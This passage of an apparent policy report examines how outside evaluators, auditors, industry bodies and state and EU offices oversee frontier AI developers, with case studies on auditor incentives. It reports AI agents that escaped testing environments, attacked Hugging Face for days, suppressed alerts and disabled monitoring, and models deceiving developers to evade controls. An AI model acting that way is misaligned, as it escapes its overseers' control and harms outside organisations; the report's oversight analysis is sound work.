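| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | The scope, and redaction of non-public information other than the broad terms |
| Acceleration assessment, Anthropic | Internal data and staff over eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had happened |

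OpenAI had the most formal control over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

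There is a good case for some company review, because a company will show an outsider much less if it can't stop the outsider from publishing its trade secrets by mistake. But a company can check for secrets without controlling the conclusions, and the Frontier Risk Report came closer to separating the two.

A company can also influence a reporter without exercising any formal right. METR disclosed that its need for good relations affected the Frontier Risk Report. It challenged redactions only when they seemed fairly important, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good practice, but a reporter that needs to be invited back may be quicker to decide that a claim is weak. METR deserves credit for disclosing this influence, though readers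 can't tell how much it changed the report.

Other evaluators seem to have even less bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release but received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms, and argued that the law should require them to allow outside evaluation.

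### Evaluators embedded in the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators could examine events as they happen and quickly follow up on vague answers. They might well have been more likely to notice the unauthorised message boards than a reporter who sends a questionnaire twice a year.

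However, Accenture is an odd choice because it already works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so it could lose business if its evaluators annoyed Anthropic. NPR reported that the companies' press releases did not address this conflict and that Anthropic did not respond to its questions. METR has less financial reason to please Anthropic, but it has no comparable permanent place inside the company. McCandlish has confirmed that METR's autumn assessment was separate from the embedded programme.

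OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, which it announced the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
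- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it discovers.

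Depending on the task, evaluators can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. They can learn much more this way than from answers to a questionnaire. METR's work on monitoring is also close to the subject that OpenAI excluded from the August investigation. Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than a check on the company, though its findings could still be useful to a compliance reporter.

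OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Outsiders can now confirm that OpenAI has engaged evaluators, which is evidence that it has begun to keep that promise. Whether the assessments are independent enough will depend largely on the agreements' terms, including whether evaluators can report when OpenAI refuses a request.

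### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a well-informed evaluator usually can't make a company act. When the UK government's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it could not properly test whether the safeguards worked in their final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that such evaluations are of limited use while evaluators can't verify that a model is safe to release and companies aren't obliged to listen to them.

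The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) attempts to measure how companies respond. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

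For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a concrete step, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers also documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

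The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a company that fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would be counted as not responding. Scoring an undisclosed insider-threat programme as zero has the same problem. The figure does show that outsiders can seldom confirm from public documents that a company acted on a warning. This is worrying because evaluators may keep finding the same faults without knowing whether anybody tried to fix them.

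The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs and transport, and recommended formal processes for companies to respond and for someone to verify the response. A recurring report could do part of this without new legal powers by listing the previous edition's serious findings, what the company says it has done about each one, and whether the evaluator was able to test the fix.

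## Auditors hired by the company they audit

METR assesses AI companies' risks by invitation and takes no fee. In September 2026, six companies agreed that each would hire an outside auditor, much as it hires an accounting firm to check its books. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. This problem is common enough in other industries that researchers have measured it.

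### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the title of the text as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes the text, each company promised to:

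- run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to check that the controls are working and that somebody fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
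- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company picks its own auditor. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four promises requires the company to show the report to anyone else. Outsiders might therefore learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found.

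The phrase "operating as intended" also gives the company discretion, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring software to check one agent in a thousand. An auditor who confirms that it does so can write a favourable report, even if the other 999 agents are misbehaving. The auditor would be checking whether the software follows an internal design, which outsiders may never have seen, and not whether the design is adequate.

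On 3 December 2026 White House officials met the companies to set some dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December the companies were to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they would "aim" for the board committee to meet and review compliance with the Accord.

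The order is a little odd because companies could hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, and the committee could meet before the auditor has tested anything. The first review will therefore probably show that the team, the auditor and the standards exist, but provide little evidence of how well they work.

The committee's review is the closest thing the Accord has to a compliance report, but the committee's members sit on the board of the company they review. Independent directors usually have no job at the company or major business with it, and they may ask hard questions. They still owe their duties to the company, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them.

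### Supporters and critics

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the arrangement a promising way to oversee a technology that changes quickly. Companies can hire a specialist without waiting for the government to license one, and the auditor may find a faulty procedure before it causes harm. If something goes wrong, the audits could help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. A company may also be more open with an auditor it chose, though possibly because it chose one unlikely to cause trouble.

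Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Companies may still face consequences for ignoring it. The Cato Institute notes a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The FTC has used its anti-deception powers this way before, but it is unclear whether it would do so here, because the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. According to Duball, when Trump listed agencies that could deal with harmful uses of the models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

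Even the Cato Institute thinks the Accord leaves important questions open, including who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action, and what happens if a new developer declines to sign. It worries most that an administration with no defined powers could punish companies more or less as it pleased. Having an auditor's finding on file would then be risky for a company, which may give it another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

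In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might test controls it helped design, or accept a scope that leaves out the biggest risks, and the company could still claim to have kept its promise. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit their work to independent review. Her objections are reasonable, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

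Others doubt that better auditing rules would be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. Some signatories don't claim that the Accord is sufficient either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both described it as "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility".

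### How a compliance review could work

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) had already discussed many of these gaps. It examines how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and organises the design of such a review around six questions. The table applies those questions to the Accord and adds one demanding answer to each for comparison.

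| Question | Under the Accord | A demanding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | An auditor the company picks | A qualified auditor whom somebody else picks |
| What sources can the reviewer use? | Not specified | Any relevant records and staff the reviewer asks for |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | By whether controls operate "as intended" | By criteria set in advance for each commitment |
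| What do outsiders learn? | Nothing promised | Findings, scope and any refusals of access |
| What happens after a bad finding? | The company fixes it and a board committee oversees this | The company delays the release until the auditor has tested the fix |
| When does the review take place? | No interval specified | Every year, and before each major release |

For each question, Homewood and colleagues suggest a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach. If a company promised to test every major model for biological risk, an auditor doing a modest review might read the test reports the company supplied and privately tell the board whether each report predates its model's launch. In a much more thorough review, the auditor would also look for undeclared models and publish a finding.

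A company can be ambitious on one of the six questions and modest on another, and some combinations could mislead readers. METR had extensive access for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but the assessment was heavily redacted. A company could truthfully advertise the depth of such a review while keeping the awkward parts private. Readers need the answers to all six questions to judge a favourable result.

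Homewood and colleagues also acknowledge that reviews have drawbacks. An auditor with access to sensitive systems is another person a spy could target, the work takes staff time, and a bad finding can damage a company's reputation. Only companies that allow a review risk this damage, which is a good argument for asking every developer to undergo one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can support. At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, with roughly the access that companies already allow in the better outside evaluations. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on the company's own statements. Level 4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and it might support an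 international agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend starting with level 1 and treating level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The scale would help with Desai's complaint that two companies can keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. SecureBio's four days with a model and METR's eleven weeks inside a company could both count as independent evaluation, but customers could see from a published level that the two were not equivalent. The level describes how closely the auditor looked, however, not what the auditor found. Somebody also has to decide which level an audit has reached. If the auditor decides, and the company would like to advertise a higher level, that decision could face the same pressure as the audit.

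### The terms companies have offered

Well before the Accord, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This is close to what Homewood and colleagues describe, but Anthropic did not promise to publish the review.

Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports assess risk rather than compliance, so they are not evidence that the yearly compliance review is still in place. The 2024 promise is current only if the version now in force includes it.

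G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, also provided for outside review in its February 2025 framework. The company still had a framework that December, when METR included it in a comparison, but this doesn't show that anyone had carried out the review. A later compliance report could check both promises by asking each company who did its last review and when.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators at Anthropic. Under the terms Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

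Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit has already failed if the company reserves a right to redact. That seems too strong, since few companies would show anyone their source code without that right. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, made the narrower point that companies will make redactions for political and commercial reasons. An unfavourable finding often rests on proprietary facts, so a company could remove the facts and leave a conclusion that nobody can check.

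Chiodo and Edwards also worry that auditors who work alongside employees for months will befriend them and find it harder to criticise them. This could happen even to an unpaid auditor. Yet Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people more than documents, because an auditor with a million files may not know where to look. Auditors probably can't get that access without befriending some employees, which is a reason to rotate auditors rather than keep them out.

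Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the November agreements with four evaluators that OpenAI linked to the Accord. It reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and METR's assessment of alignment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be unfriendly, but the article quotes much of this from the companies' own announcements.

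The agreements also go further than the Accord in some ways. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication, all of which the Accord leaves open. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the Accord. But he finds that it falls short of the 12 September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of evaluators with access like an employee's. A reporter could fairly record that OpenAI has not yet kept that pledge.

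Staff also have to feel able to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees believe Balesni, auditors may learn less from interviews, whatever the written terms allow.

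### The assessments of Facebook's privacy programme

The FTC has already tried the Accord's basic design on one of the signatories. In 2011 it accused Facebook, now called Meta, of breaking its privacy promises to users. The resulting order, final in August 2012, required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have it independently assessed every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, though an FTC official had to approve the choice.

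This arrangement was stronger than the Accord in several respects. The order was legally binding, and the FTC could read the assessments and seek penalties for violations.

PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough from February 2015 to February 2017 to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A researcher had collected the data in 2014 through a personality quiz, which also took information about the friends of anyone who installed it. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

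The researcher had collected the data before the period PwC assessed, but Facebook learned in December 2015 that he had passed it on. For more than a year of that period, then, the company knew that an outside developer had misused its users' data. The public learned the scale of the problem from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee, not from the assessments.

PwC's conclusion may still have been correct, because it judged the controls against the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it. If that description included few checks on what developers did with data after they received it, all the listed controls could work while developers passed the data to others. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the privacy lawyer Megan Gray argued that the assessments relied heavily on management's own claims and were much weaker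 than the word "audit" suggests. The FTC released the 2017 assessment with heavy redactions, so readers couldn't see how PwC had tested the most important controls.

In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle. The FTC kept the outside assessments but changed their rules. The assessor must now gather and test evidence independently and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor as well as approve one. The assessor also reports every quarter to an independent privacy committee of the board.

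That committee resembles the one in the Accord, but the Accord has no rule like the FTC's about independent evidence. An AI auditor could therefore repeat PwC's approach and still comply with the Accord. The companies could easily fix this by putting the FTC's rule into their contracts with auditors.

The Facebook case doesn't show that the fee was to blame. An unpaid assessor with the same narrow question and the same documents might have reached the same conclusion. Isolating the effect of payment would require comparing auditors who do the same job under different payment arrangements.

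### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made that comparison in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, some highly polluting plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. Under the new system:

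- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant;
- independent engineers returned to some plants and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust from their chimneys. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where one would expect invented readings to fall.

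Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one. The old system's problem was therefore mostly its incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator could order a plant to close.

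The trial is much stronger evidence than the Facebook case, since the random selection rules out most other explanations. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements, so a company that copied only the cheapest part couldn't count on the same result.

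Random assignment would be harder to use for AI audits than for pollution audits. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditing firms, whereas the Accord has six signatories and only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model well. If only three auditors were qualified for a task, random assignment would soon return each one to a company it had audited before. An auditor might also need months to understand one developer's systems, and assigning a new one each year would waste much of that work.

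The other changes look easier to copy. Companies could pay into a fund that sets the fees and pays the auditors. This would also help with a problem Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised with CNBC in the article Formosa Deportiva reposted, that nobody has settled who should pay for this work. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first auditor's checks, for example by rereading 100 transcripts and comparing its conclusions with the audit's. Repeating checks would work better for questions such as whether a test took place before a launch than for broad judgements about risk, on which two honest auditors may disagree.

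Even an honest report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In Gujarat the reports went to a regulator, but under the Accord they go to the company's own board. Copying the Gujarat programme but still sending the reports to the board might make audits more truthful without making companies behave much better.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning an industry body that could change some of this. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises The Information's reporting, which relies on anonymous sources. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would certify outside auditors and set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. As of September, the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

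Certification would address part of Desai's complaint, because a company could no longer call anyone it liked a qualified auditor. Auditors who could lose their certificates for false reports would also have more reason to be honest. But as described, the company would still pick its auditor from the certified list and pay it. Gujarat's auditors also came from a regulated profession, and under the old system most violations still went unreported.

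The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the body that polices American brokerage firms, but FINRA's role goes well beyond certification. It examines firms with its own staff, paid from all its members' fees, so a firm can't replace an examiner it dislikes. It can also fine a firm or expel it from the business. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must be FINRA members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA.

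The planned authority would have no government oversight. The companies originally wanted some, according to The Information, but the idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has said what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Unless a law required membership, a company could presumably leave after an unwelcome finding, although one operating in Illinois would still face the audits that state law requires.

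Who runs the authority would also matter. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appoint its leaders, auditors would depend on those companies for their certificates as well as their contracts. An auditor who offended one of them might lose its certificate as well as that client. The authority could avoid much of this risk by choosing a majority of its board from outside the industry, collecting a fixed fee from every member and assigning the auditors itself. The companies could write these rules into its founding documents without waiting for Congress.

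## Public offices that must report on AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers since September 2025, and the EU has given a public office powers over general-purpose AI models. A company can't escape these rules without giving up the market, whereas it could leave an industry body after an unwelcome finding. All four jurisdictions make developers send officials documents that the public doesn't see. The officials have lighter duties than the developers, and mostly don't have to tell the public whether a particular company kept its promises.

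### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework for up to $1 million per violation. Before the law, such a developer risked little more than criticism. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so losing the case might harm a developer more than the penalty itself.

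Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer's own claims are now slightly better evidence than they used to be, because a false one may be illegal. The rule also gives company lawyers a reason to delete claims they can't support, and it may lead them to delete some supportable claims too.

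Developers file their documents with the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The summaries could be valuable because they cover the period before a launch, when there is usually no system card. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 doesn't give the office a right to see the assessment behind it, test a model or visit the company.

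From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must write a similar report on what employees have disclosed under the law's whistleblower protections. Neither report has to cover whether developers followed their frameworks, even in anonymised form.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke it.

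Nobody has reported that the Hugging Face breach hurt anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it fit the fourth kind of incident. Lawyers could disagree about whether it did. California's first yearly report might therefore leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026. If the report does include it, most readers will recognize the company even with OpenAI's name removed.

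Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex and of violating SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). The group can publish its allegations, but it can't sue under SB 53 or make the attorney general respond.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

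Much of New York's law matches California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York's office also receives regular summaries of risks from internal use, as California's does. But New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline helps little if the developer doesn't notice the incident.

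The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the office to produce a yearly report from 1 January 2028. The report must contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, any recommended changes to the law, and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". The anonymity requirement applies to the incidents, so the office could probably name a developer that had failed to publish a framework, since anyone can see that on the company's website. Whether it does so will depend on the people who run it. They must send the report to the governor and legislative leaders, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it.

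The office does have to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement, which identifies a developer's owners, offices and contacts. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, so a reader who knows that a company sells such a model there can look for its name on the list. This checks whether the developer has filed its paperwork, but not whether it tests its models.

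The penalties are larger than California's but still small. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 for a full year. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one. These violations include a large developer breaking its own framework.

The Act gives the office no express power to inspect a developer or order an audit. But the office can write rules requiring developers to report or publish more where that would improve safety and transparency. It could, for example, ask each developer for a yearly list of the models it had tested and the dates of the tests. If the office published this list, it would be very useful to a reporter working only from the public record.

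### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that no other state requires this. The requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* reports that the bill passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 votes to none.

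The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 but does not require developers to have a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. They report critical safety incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

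An auditor who examines one company's compliance can mark each of its commitments "met" or "not met", which no official in California or New York has to do. If the public sees the findings, these audits could become the closest thing in American law to a compliance report. A version with only the auditor's general opinion would be much less useful, because readers couldn't tell which commitments the auditor had checked.

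The developer hires the auditor, so the auditor has the same incentive that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework promises little could easily pass an audit.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would at least show the public who was doing this work and give auditors a reason to protect their reputations. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence could attract companies that would otherwise refuse scrutiny, but it would also make the certificate more valuable to them and so increase the pressure on certifiers to grant it.

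### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the office. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

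These powers are much stronger than those of the American offices. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access can extend to source code. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

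It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for breaking the rules, refusing access, or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Penalising incomplete answers is especially useful because it gives a developer a reason to declare every model.

The office's duty to report is weak by comparison. The Commission must periodically review how the Act is working, but the Act does not require a yearly account of whether each developer complied. Confidentiality rules also protect much of what companies submit. Officials in Brussels could soon know more about developers' compliance than METR does, while the public might learn about it only when the Commission announces a case.

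| Regime | Office that receives filings | Regular public product | Does it name a company's compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly incident report from 2027 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from 2028, and a list of developers that have filed | Only on filing, unless the office chooses to add more |
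| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management and homeland security agency | Developers' frameworks; yearly audits begin in 2028 | Each audit covers one company, so published findings would |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | No yearly report on developers | Only when the Commission announces a case |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A lawsuit can make public information that a yearly report leaves out. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. California was the first state to sue over these attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026).

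The allegations are untested. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents its facts as based on "information and belief", and his office wrote it to win a case. Bonta is an elected official who has taken a public position against the company, so the complaint is best read much like USTR's reports on China, as more reliable on particulars than in overall tone.

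Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public, mainly by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to keep them from breaking out and doing damage, and by assuring them that its experimental sessions ran under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the testing environment.

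A court could test some of these statements more easily than others. "Robust" monitoring could mean almost anything, and OpenAI might point to software that caught many other problems. The assurance about constant oversight is more specific. If agents attacked another company for two and a half days and OpenAI learned of it only afterwards, from Hugging Face, as the complaint states, it is hard to see who was overseeing them. OpenAI could answer that automated monitoring was running throughout but failed.

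OpenAI's assurances would look dishonest if an employee saw the warning signs and let the tests continue, but careless if its monitoring system never raised an alarm. Internal messages could show which happened. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure supports the claim that the safeguards were weak, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew in June.

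The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so the case may also involve SB 53. But Bonta didn't need an AI law to challenge a company's safety promises, and the older laws let him ask for more than SB 53's penalties. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

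### What OpenAI allegedly withheld

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation he announced in September. His office served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, apparently around the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026; Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly supplied some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. Johnson, who had asked OpenAI for comment, also reports these claims (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

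According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. Some of the incidents may be attacks on other companies, and others may be agents that opened a web page they shouldn't have. An outsider would need the list that OpenAI allegedly refused to hand over to tell them apart.

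OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the breach, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

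The point about other labs is fair, since Anthropic's models have also broken into outside organisations during tests, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. The two sides flatly disagree about the subpoena. Companies often object that a demand is too broad and negotiate over it for months, and giving a prosecutor a list of their failures is riskier than describing them in a blog post. What Bonta calls stonewalling could therefore be a fairly ordinary early stage of an investigation.

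This is still awkward for OpenAI, which published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September. In it, the company said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports. If OpenAI was withholding a list of known incidents two months later, a reporter could reasonably ask whether the framework covers them. For now, the finding should be "not determinable", because only one side has described what was handed over.

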